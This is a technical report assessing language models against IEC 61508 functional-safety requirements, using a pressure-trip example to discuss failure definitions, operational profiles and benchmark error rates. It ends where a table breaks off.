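The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a similar view of AI in general. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET describes a gap between AI and conventional good practice that engineers will have to close with alternative safety arguments, and finds no generally agreed norms for good practice with AI. The IET recommends caution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe.

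The two sides disagree about whether tests of a model's outputs can replace evidence about its data and training. If they can, a general-purpose model can reach class II on a task narrow enough to test; otherwise it stays in class III whatever its error rate. As Ladkin notes, the use of statistics to evaluate safety software is still controversial, and the techniques in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

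For the pressure trip as described, class III is better supported today. Class II requires identifying methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and saying that such methods probably exist is not enough. An engineer who wants to argue for class II should limit the claim to one fixed version of the model, one instruction and one plant, and write out the properties, methods and acceptance criteria for all three stages. The first two stages would be the weakest part of the argument. The answer could change, because TR 5469 bases its classification of class III on what people knew when it was published.

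### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 does not replace IEC 61508, and the edition in force contains one line about AI. The fifth row of Table A.2 in IEC 61508-3:2010, which lists techniques for designing software architecture, reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard grades this technique "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. At SIL 1 the grade is "neither recommended nor not recommended", as *AI at work* (2021) reports.

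*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets this row as a general rule that AI is not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. It traces the reason to Table C.2, which lists properties that AI may undermine, including correctness with respect to the safety specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictability, and a design that people can verify and test. It also finds that AI is banned at high integrity levels in nuclear power plants and aircraft, while the car standard ISO 26262 doesn't mention it. On this reading, AI would not be recommended for the pressure trip, which has a SIL 2 target.

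Braband and Schäbe read the row more narrowly, and the wording supports them. Part 7 of the standard, under C.3.9, describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that developers might derive "directly from the specifications" and check against them. These are the rule-based systems of an earlier period. The next row of Table A.2, which has the same grade from SIL 2 upwards, covers dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself after a fault. Both rows concern a control system that reacts to its own faults in ways that are hard to predict. The AI row does not cover a model that makes the trip decision, because that is the function's normal work.

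Under the narrow reading, row 5 does not apply, but the rest of IEC 61508-3 still does, including its requirements for a software safety specification and for verification against it. A general-purpose model has trouble meeting those requirements at any SIL, so the narrow reading doesn't make the model much easier to accept. Row 5 is a poor reason to reject a model, but other parts of the standard support rejecting it.

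### The third edition

IEC circulated drafts of the third edition for voting in February 2025. They refer to AI by "software technology class" and point to TR 5469 for details. The draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A plant could therefore claim a SIL for the hardware that runs a class III model, but not for the model itself.

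IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, has a wider scope, which lists class I and then "class II and III" together without any condition. Notes to the scope refer readers to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series. Read alone, this scope would bring a class III language model within the standard, but it is a weak basis for that claim because Part 3 is meant to be used only with Part 1, whose scope is narrower. The draft's foreword also limits its AI content to references to outside guidance, so the draft contains no method by which a class III model could comply. Taken literally, the foreword would also exclude the old row on fault correction.

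The inconsistency may be an editing mistake. The draft of Part 1 cites Part 4's definitions of the classes as clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, while the draft of Part 3 cites them as 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the contents list of IEC's draft of Part 4, 3.2.17 is an unrelated term about checking software tools, so the numbering in Part 1 appears to be out of date.

The final text may have resolved this. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The register entries for IEC's Part 1 and IEC's Part 3 show that voting on both closed on 13 November but give no result, so the edition's approval is not yet confirmed. The summary of the final Part 1 still mentions a clarification of AI by technology class. The summary of the final Part 3 no longer lists AI among the changes, so it is unclear whether its scope still names class III. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose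 members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Until then the 2010 edition applies.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The route for class II in the draft of Part 1 depends on TS 22440. TS stands for technical specification, which can contain requirements, unlike a technical report. Specialists from the ISO and IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing it together, as they did TR 5469. It has three parts:

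- Part 1 contains the requirements, for use together with the functional safety standards that apply to the equipment.
- Part 2 contains guidance.
- Part 3 contains examples of application.

All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 says the document applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. Language models are therefore in scope, although the proposal does not discuss general-purpose models. The proposal and BSI's description of Part 3 both include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Such threats matter for a model that reads operators' notes, because someone could write a note to mislead it.

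ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts of TS 22440. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the register of the Serbian standards institute. Even if the third edition of IEC 61508 passes its vote, engineers will not be able to follow its route for class II until the requirements in TS 22440 are available. An assessor who places a language model in class II today has only the advice in TR 5469.

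## Defining a dangerous failure and the conditions of use

Before anyone can test a model against the pressure trip's limit of 1 missed overpressure in 360, engineers have to settle what counts as one demand, which outputs are dangerous, who or what judges the outputs, and how often each kind of demand occurs. Two teams that made different choices could both test the same model correctly and report error rates that differ a hundredfold.

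### One demand

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes tests of the software in a nuclear reactor's main protection system. A demand was a set of circumstances, shown by the sensor readings, in which the system had to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Each test case was therefore a sequence of readings over time. By the same rule, one demand on the pressure trip begins when the real pressure passes 12 bar and ends when the valve has closed or it is too late to close it. The software may call the model many times during that demand, but all the calls together count as one outcome.

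The error rate per call can therefore be very different from the failure rate per demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the sign detector to fail in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. On each approach, a neural network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai calculates that the network may then miss the sign in up to 10% of individual images. If each image independently has a 10% chance of a miss, the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images about once in 20,000 approaches. An assessor who compared the 10% directly with the target would reject a detector that meets it.

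The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they aren't, because the images show the same scene moments apart. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirement, and expects developers to verify the finished detector on realistic sequences. In the worst case, the network would miss the same signs in every image, and the system would overlook 1 sign in 10, 500 times the target. Repeated calls to a language model during one overpressure aren't independent either.

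In conversations with a language model, it is less obvious where a demand starts and ends. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, suggests that a demand can be one question and answer when the task is narrow, but may be a whole conversation when the task is settling a billing dispute. Engineers also have to decide what the system clears between demands. If the model could still see last month's conversation, a false alarm in it might influence today's answer, so each demand on the trip should start with an empty conversation.

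### Safe and dangerous outputs

According to *Safe vs Dangerous*, the chipmaker Analog Devices' guide to the definitions in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a failure is safe only if it trips the system or makes a trip more likely. A failure that makes the safety function less likely to work is dangerous. A third category, "no effect", covers failures in a part that belongs to the function but has no direct effect on it. Sorting a component's failures into these categories requires knowing what the function is for, so the supplier of a general-purpose model can't do it. For example, the dangerous answer is "hold" on this vessel but would be "close" on a cooling water pipe.

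The model doesn't always give a usable "close" or "hold". Its output may arrive too late, be in a form the software can't read, or be a refusal to make a safety decision. Whether these failures are dangerous depends on what the surrounding software does when it has no usable answer.

| Output | If the valve stays open unless the model answers "close" | If the valve closes unless the model answers "hold" in time |
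|---|---|---|
| Missed trip: "hold" during a real overpressure | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| False trip: "close" at normal pressure | Safe | Safe |
| Late answer during a real overpressure | Dangerous | Safe |
| Unreadable answer during a real overpressure | Dangerous | Safe |
| Refusal during a real overpressure | Dangerous | Safe |

Engineers need a deadline to recognise a late answer. If the vessel could burst 60 seconds after the pressure passes 12 bar and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the answer has to arrive within 50 seconds. A model that writes out its working at length may miss that deadline on cases that are hard for it.

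Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 overpressures. The model outputs "close" in time in 990 of them, outputs "hold" in two, answers too late in three, returns an unreadable answer in four and returns a refusal in one. Its accuracy is 99% whether the software leaves the valve open or closes it by default. If the valve stays open by default, all ten failures are dangerous and the model's share of the PFD is 0.01. If the valve closes by default, only the two "hold" answers are dangerous and the model's share is 0.002. Only the 0.002 fits within the 0.0028 left after the valve's share.

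Closing by default can shut the plant down unnecessarily. If the model also failed to give a usable answer 8 times in 1,000 at normal pressure, and the software called it once a minute, this would happen 11 or 12 times a day. The timer and the code that reads the answer would also become part of the safety function, so developers would have to build them to the standard for SIL 2.

A more accurate model may be more dangerous in such a design. Zhao cites a comparison of older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models by Zhou and colleagues. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Suppose a new version of the trip's model turned five of its eight unusable answers into four correct answers and one "hold". Accuracy would rise to 99.4%, but dangerous failures would rise from two to three, a rate of 0.003, which is over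 the limit.

### Judging the outputs

An oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output was a failure. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that IEC 61508 attaches to statistical testing, including an adequate way of detecting any failure that occurs. Reactor protection meets this condition easily, because every simulated incident should end in a trip.

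The pressure trip is nearly as easy if the engineers test it on a simulator. The simulator holds the true pressure, so a short program can check whether the valve closed before the deadline, and nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. The program must use the true pressure, not the transmitter's reading, because during a calibration the transmitter may read 14 bar while the vessel is at 9 bar, and "hold" is then the right answer.

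Judging is much harder if the model writes advice for an operator, because someone has to decide whether "watch the inlet closely" was an adequate response to 14 bar. Zhao notes that human raters disagree, and that language models used as judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own output. Several judges may also share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Zhao proposes having experts audit a sample of cases and accounting for the judge's estimated error in the final result.

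At the failure rates that matter for safety, a mediocre judge can change whether a model appears to meet its limit. Suppose a model has a true PFD of 0.005 and a limit of 0.0028. A judge that misses half of the dangerous failures would report 0.0025, and the model would appear to meet the limit. A judge that catches every dangerous failure but also wrongly marks 1 in 100 good answers as dangerous would report about 0.015.

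The scoring rule can also be too generous. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of a set of Python programming tasks when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when any of three attempts could pass. The difference is small, but a trip that acts on the model's first answer gains nothing from a correct second or third.

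### How often each demand occurs

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that a system meets in real use. The PFD combines it with the outcomes. In the form Zhao gives, for software that always responds to a demand in the same way,

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where the sum runs over every possible demand x, P(x) is the probability that a demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the response is a dangerous failure and 0 if it isn't. The table applies this to one model at two plants, with invented figures. At both plants the model answers "hold" if the log still contains an old note about calibrating the transmitter, and is right in every other situation.

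| Situation when the pressure passes 12 bar | F | Plant A: probability | Plant A: contribution | Plant B: probability | Plant B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear alarms, no notes | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Clear alarms, notes on unrelated work | 0 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Flood of alarms | 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Old calibration note still in the log | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
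| Total | | 1 | PFD 0.002 | 1 | PFD 0.020 |

A test with one question for each situation would give an error rate of 25%. The model's PFD is 0.002 at plant A, which is acceptable, and 0.020 at plant B, which is four times the target for the entire trip. The only difference is that technicians at plant B are slower to clear old notes.

Because a language model may answer the same input differently on different runs, F becomes a probability between 0 and 1. If the old note misled the model in three runs out of ten, F would be 0.3 and the PFD at plant B would be 0.006.

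Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school multiple-choice reading questions. Their method, HIP-LLM, weights the results by how often each kind of task occurs and gives a range of plausible reliabilities instead of a single score. As they raised the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 51.7% and then 90%, the inferred reliability fell sharply at each step. A plain weighted average of the two scores gives failure rates of about 13%, 28% and 41% for those shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, was much less sensitive to the change, and its failure rate by the same average rises only from about 11% to 15%.

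These profiles were constructed from benchmark questions, not from measurements of what any group of users asks. The experiment therefore shows how much the assumed mix of questions can matter, but doesn't give the failure rate in any real use. It also suggests that an assessor who is unsure of the profile should prefer a model with even performance over one with a slightly higher average.

A plant that overpressures once in ten years has almost no record of demands. In the reactor case Littlewood and Wright describe, the utility had a simulator, and the parties agreed that it could produce demands representative of real operation. Engineers could simulate the pressure in the vessel similarly. The notes are harder to simulate, because engineers have no physical law for predicting what a tired technician will write during an emergency.

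An error in the profile matters most for rare situations. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the real demands match this mix, the tests support a PFD of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the rarest class makes up about 10% of real demands instead of the assumed 0.2%, the same tests support a PFD no better than 0.04. With 300 more tests of that class, the PFD rises only to about 0.0022. For the trip, the easy precaution would be to test old calibration notes far more often than they are expected to occur, and then weight the results by the profile.

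Public benchmarks rarely follow an operational profile. Zhao compares benchmarks built from difficult questions to the tests programmers use to find faults, which concentrate on hard cases. The number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. In a study of large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

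An operational profile also describes ordinary use, not attacks. Someone who writes notes to mislead the model will choose wording that works, even if it was rare before. Zhao therefore leaves security to a separate argument, and warns that a low average failure probability does not by itself make a system safe.

### The same demand in different words

Engineers can't list every possible note in the profile, so they have to group them. "Transmitter being calibrated" and "PT in cal" describe the same situation, and a profile would normally treat them as one demand, although the model may answer them differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That model is old, and the experiment did not measure how often users choose the formats that lower accuracy, but it shows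 that testing only one wording can miss large differences in accuracy.

Zhao handles this with a second distribution within each demand, which gives the probability of each way of expressing it. If the model at plant B were misled only by the abbreviated note, and technicians abbreviated it 30% of the time, F for that demand would be 0.3. The engineers need evidence for the 30%, for example from old logs, and they have to check that each variation leaves the right answer unchanged. If they have already listed the two wordings as separate demands, they mustn't count the variation again.

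Zhao proposes this as a research programme and has not yet tested the whole method, but the advice to sample real wordings is sound. If one engineer wrote all the notes in a test set, the test measures only how well the model handles that engineer's wording.

### Checking what the model receives

Some failures do not depend on the model's ability. If the transmitter's reading freezes at 9 bar and no alarm sounds, the model receives the same input during an overpressure as on an ordinary day. Any model that reliably keeps the plant running on ordinary days will therefore miss the overpressure.

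*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) introduces a check for this problem called an answerability audit. The audit pairs one command to an industrial controller, such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM", with two machine states that require opposite answers. The command is allowed if the light curtain, a safety sensor that detects a person reaching in, is clear, and forbidden if something is blocking the beam. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers correctly for both states.

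Without the machine state, the two inputs are the same, so a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one of the two right. Random answers don't help, because a model that outputs "allow" with probability q is right with probability q in one state and 1 − q in the other, which still averages one correct answer out of two.

The researchers tested 15 pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, only one state variable differed. The pairs were part of a set of 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. Four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters judged every case from the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and then with the machine state added as well. Each model answered five times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies and denial rates the researchers report.

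| Model | Correct pairs, command only | Correct pairs, with rules | Correct pairs, with rules and state | Unsafe commands allowed, with state | Safe commands denied, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 20 of 33 | 2 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 15 of 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
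| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 17 |

No model could reliably tell the two states apart without seeing them, even with the rules. The three correct pairs in the first two columns came from models whose answers varied between identical runs, so those pairs reflect chance. When given the state, three of the four models improved. To check whether these models were using the values, the researchers swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the right answers. The four models then got 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs right, almost the same as before.

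Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B denied everything. They scored 34% and 66%, and the scores differed only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

The paired score does not measure dangerous failures either. Llama 3.1 8B got no pairs right with the state, yet it let through only one unsafe command, as few as the best model, because it denied almost everything. A trip that behaved like this would have a low PFD but would constantly shut the plant down, so engineers also need a limit on false trips.

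Unusable answers were common when the models had the rules but no state. Llama gave no clear verdict in 15 of the 50 cases, and Qwen in 37. Every case produced a verdict in a rerun that raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The rerun also ran each case three times instead of five, so the longer limit may not be the only reason. Even a minor setting like this could change how often the trip falls back on its default.

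A text filter placed in front of the controller has the same limitation. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers considered harmless under normal conditions. Rules are enough for some other decisions. Mistral 7B denied 32 of 35 commands with values outside the permitted ranges when it was given those ranges, compared with eight when it was not.

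An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 50 cases and all 15 pairs right. This result is circular, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to decide the right answers. It confirms that the rules and state contained enough information, but does not show that the rules would keep a real machine safe. An engineer also has little reason to use a language model for a decision that fixed rules can settle.

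The test is small. The researchers wrote the commands, chose the machine states and made up all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real controller. No command ran on real or simulated equipment. The models are far smaller than the strongest ones available in 2026, so their scores with the state are weak evidence of how well a leading model would do. The result without the state is more general, because a larger model cannot supply a missing reading either. All the state values in the test were complete and up to date, so the study does not show how a model would handle a stale one, such as a reading from a transmitter that has frozen at 9 bar.

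## Comparing published error rates with the targets

The best language models of late 2026 get about 2% of carefully checked easy questions wrong. The lowest error rate on the arithmetic and text-handling questions among them is about 1 in 1,000. A model from April 2026 failed one in five attempts at customer-service jobs that take many steps.

These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually with an answer key. None of the tasks involves a safety function, so none of the errors was a dangerous failure in the sense of IEC 61508. An assessor can still compare the rates with the SIL limits by treating every error as dangerous and every test question as one demand. The result is a rough estimate, good only to an order of magnitude, and does not count as a PFD.

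### Errors in the answer key

People make mistakes when they write answer keys. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A model that answers every question correctly would have a measured error rate of 1%, because it disagrees with the key on those 10. A model that agrees with the whole key would have a measured error rate of zero but a true error rate of 1%.

More generally, let w be the share of questions with a wrong key and m the measured error rate. The true error rate e on the same questions can differ from m by up to w in either direction:

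m − w ≤ e ≤ m + w

Since m can't be negative, the upper end of this range never drops below w. If the answer key is wrong on 1% of the questions, no score can show that a model errs on less than 1% of them. A longer benchmark doesn't help if its key has the same error rate. A benchmark could support the SIL 3 number of 0.001 only if its key were wrong on fewer than 1 question in 1,000.

Many popular benchmarks are much worse than that. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 of them to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. From a sample of 300 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they removed 26 that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, and corrected one answer. One contradictory problem begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.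 After the cleaning, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. About three quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP therefore came from the benchmark. The method can miss a bad question if every model's answer matches the answer key.

OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model in that comparison, made 2 errors on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions (0.7%) and none on the 273 SVAMP questions, with one attempt at each question. Even a perfect score on 273 questions is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as about 1.1%, slightly above the SIL 2 limit.

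The models are nearly two years old, but one of their weaknesses would matter in a model that reads alarm logs. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such questions were rare in the benchmark, so the weakness had little effect on the overall scores.

### Easy questions with checked answers

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, published the best recent measurements on easy tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with four versions of the same task. About 58% of the questions include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

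Four people tried one question from each group, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. The researchers then audited the remaining 251 groups, all written specially for the purpose, and discarded 115, nearly half, mostly because of ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or versions that changed the task.

Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools, which gave 3,264 answers per model. Wrong answers, refusals and missing answers all counted as errors. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest error rate at 2.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 2.7% and Gemini 4 Neon at 3.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 had an error rate of 6.6%, including 0.6% refusals, which would be safe failures in a trip that closes the valve by default. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest error rate at 31%.

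Another model graded the answers, and a check of its grading suggested that about 3% of the answers it marked wrong were defensible. That is about 0.3% of all answers, so the benchmark can measure an error rate of 2% but not one of 0.2%. The check did not cover wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

People made more mistakes than the best models. Working without calculators, they got 9.2% of the questions they tried in the final benchmark wrong. People did best on questions about images, but misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. For the pressure trip, this is a reason to give the model the pressure as a number rather than a picture of a gauge.

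The error rate also depends on how long the model reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate rose from 2.2% to 5.1% at its lowest reasoning setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A plant that shortens the reasoning to meet the trip's 50-second deadline therefore has to use the error rate measured at the lower setting.

The published scores imply that almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 wrong answers came from about a dozen questions, which it got wrong on all or nearly all of its six attempts. Such errors are systematic, like the wrongly typed pressure limit. An error in the answer key would produce the same pattern if the model always answered correctly, so only a person who checks the question can tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

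On the 160 mathematical and algorithmic questions, which include sorting lists and following formatting rules, GPT-6.2 Astra made one mistake in 960 answers. Kelly and colleagues don't report this count, but it follows from their strictest score, the chance that four answers to each of the four questions in a group are all correct. If one of the six answers to a question is wrong, that chance falls to a third for its group. Averaging over the 40 groups gives the published score of 98.3%. A second mistake would have lowered the score further.

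One mistake in 960 is a rate of about 0.001, on the border between the SIL 2 and SIL 3 ranges. If all 960 answers were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.005 at 95% confidence, which is within SIL 2. But they aren't independent, because six answers to one question provide much less information than answers to six different questions. Zhao likewise notes that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. If an assessor counts only the 160 questions, the upper limit rises to about 0.03, which is within SIL 1.

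### Rates below 1 in 1,000

Measuring rarer errors takes so many more questions that a program has to write them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned nine school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. Each template has a formula that gives the right answer to every version, so a person has to check only nine formulas instead of 900,000 answers.

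They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b at a low reasoning setting. Each result is the majority vote of 4 to 24 answers, and a tie counts as an error. Single answers would probably be wrong more often, since error rates fell as the number of votes grew.

With 24 votes, gpt-oss-20b was wrong on 0.017% of the versions of a problem about the lengths of fish, which is within the SIL 3 limit. On a problem about rolling dice, it was wrong on 1.9%, which is only within the SIL 1 limit. The error rates differ by a factor of about 110, even though both are school maths problems. An assessor therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one narrow task applies to another that looks similar.

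On four of the nine templates, gpt-oss-20b made no errors. Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of about 5 errors in a million for these, based on a million draws. But they drew from a stored pool of answers to about 100,000 versions, and drawing the same answers again adds no new evidence about the model. A hundred thousand independent votes without an error would support an upper limit of about 5 in 100,000. That would still meet the SIL 4 target, but only for majority votes on a single template.

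The errors clustered here too. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The template used 31 values for that fraction equally often, so the error rate for 2/7 was about 25 times the average. If 2/7 were as common on a plant as old calibration notes are at plant B, the plant's error rate would be much higher than the test average.

Guessing which tasks are easy enough for a model is also risky. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, failed to work out whether the number of ones in 11000 is odd or even. The paper proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. This measure would suit a trip that has to count alarms or compare readings, because it finds the size at which errors begin instead of averaging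 over sizes.

OpenAI has published a similarly low rate for a large commercial model. In its internal tests, which Kim and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 Thinking violated the company's safety rules in 0.056% of cases. Those rules cover things like refusing harmful requests, so although the rate is below the SIL 3 limit, it does not indicate whether the model would miss an overpressure.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

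Error rates are much higher when a model works as an agent, because one mistake can make the whole task fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up the booking and changes it, cancels it or issues a refund. An attempt fails if it leaves the airline's database in the wrong state. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files.

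An earlier study had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting failed 32.3% of attempts on the cleaned set and 48.4% on the original 50 tasks, according to Princeton's results pages for the two sets, both titled *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. Some of the difference may be because the discarded tasks were also harder.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did better, failing 20.5% of attempts on the cleaned set, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5*. That is still about twice the failure probability of 0.1 that engineers may claim for an ordinary control system.

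Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently a model succeeds or fails at a task with the score (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.829, so it had mixed results on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks. An engineer who tried each of those tasks once could easily have concluded that the agent could do it.

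Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA across two years of model releases, even though accuracy rose on both. "Reliability" here is an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, so it can't be compared with a SIL limit. The newest models in the study date from May 2026. Results on single questions suggest that consistency has improved since then, although a single question is a much simpler test than an airline booking. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of the easy questions correctly on one attempt and 97.5% correctly four times in a row.

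The study also counts harmful errors, which are closer to the idea of a dangerous failure. A language model checked each record for violations such as a wrong refund or a cancellation the customer hadn't requested. GPT-5.5 had violations in 6.4% of cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the models. These violations cost money, but no equipment depended on the agent for protection.

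Rabanser and colleagues incorrectly give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 0.00001. The limit in the standard is 0.0001, and 0.00001 is the lower edge of the SIL 4 band.

### Confident wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm if the model marks it as uncertain, because the software could then close the valve. The mark is useful only if the model applies it more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

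Kelly and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in the wrong answers to their easy questions. Doubt or alternative answers appeared in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. Grading with a second model gave lower figures but the same order. Only 4% of the wrong responses gave no definite answer. The researchers didn't check the correct answers for doubt, so models that often hedge when wrong may hedge just as often when right.

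The airline experiment did compare confidence in right and wrong answers. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 gave the successful attempt a higher rating than the failed one in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A trip that closed the valve whenever confidence was low would therefore miss many errors and cause many false trips. Most of the 15 models did worse, and discarding their lowest-rated attempts raised their accuracy no more than discarding attempts at random.

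Some wrong answers contain invented facts, and others accept a false statement in the question. Kelly and colleagues group those that accept a false statement with answers that miss a changed detail in a familiar puzzle. That group made up 8% of wrong answers, or about 0.8% of all answers from the 18 models. At the plant, the old calibration note is such a false statement, and a model that accepted it would probably sound confident.

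People make the same mistake. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

### From test questions to plant demands

Benchmark designers look for difficult questions, which makes errors look more common than they would be in routine use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of older models got it wrong in four attempts. If only 1 in 20 ordinary easy questions would pass that filter, and GPT-6.2 Astra always answered the other 19 correctly, its error rate on ordinary easy questions would be about 0.1% instead of 2.2%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a new model may fail on questions that the old ones answered correctly.

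Clean inputs have the opposite effect. Test questions are usually complete, legible and up to date, whereas a plant has frozen transmitters and half-finished notes. In the airline study, rewriting the instructions with typing errors and abbreviations did not lower GPT-5.5's accuracy. Renaming data fields and changing date formats lowered it from 79.5% to about 73%, although with 26 tasks some of that drop may be chance. On GAIA, rewritten instructions caused pronounced drops for several models. In all these cases the model still received every fact it needed, which it would not with a frozen transmitter.

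The two effects work in opposite directions, but an assessor can't assume they cancel out. For the pressure trip, real overpressures with clear alarms are probably easier than most benchmark questions, but the old calibration note may be harder than any benchmark question.

None of these benchmarks tests a model in a control room, a power grid, a process plant or a nuclear power station, and none uses questions drawn from a plant's operational profile, which reliability in the sense of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would require. The closest evidence is the controller-command study by Taukoor and colleagues, in which allowing an unsafe command is at least an error in the dangerous direction. A test for the trip would also have to include floods of alarms and count late answers as failures, which the airline and school maths tests don't do.

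### The gaps

The table gives gaps in powers of ten, so a gap of 1 means the error rate is ten times too high and a gap of 3 means it is a thousand times too high. The fourth column compares the error rate with the next stricter limit for low demand. The last column compares it with the hourly limit for SIL 1, assuming one decision a minute. Both columns count every error as dangerous.

| Model and task | Error rate and trials | Strictest PFD limit met | Gap to the next PFD limit | Gap to the SIL 1 hourly limit |
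|---|---|---|---|---|
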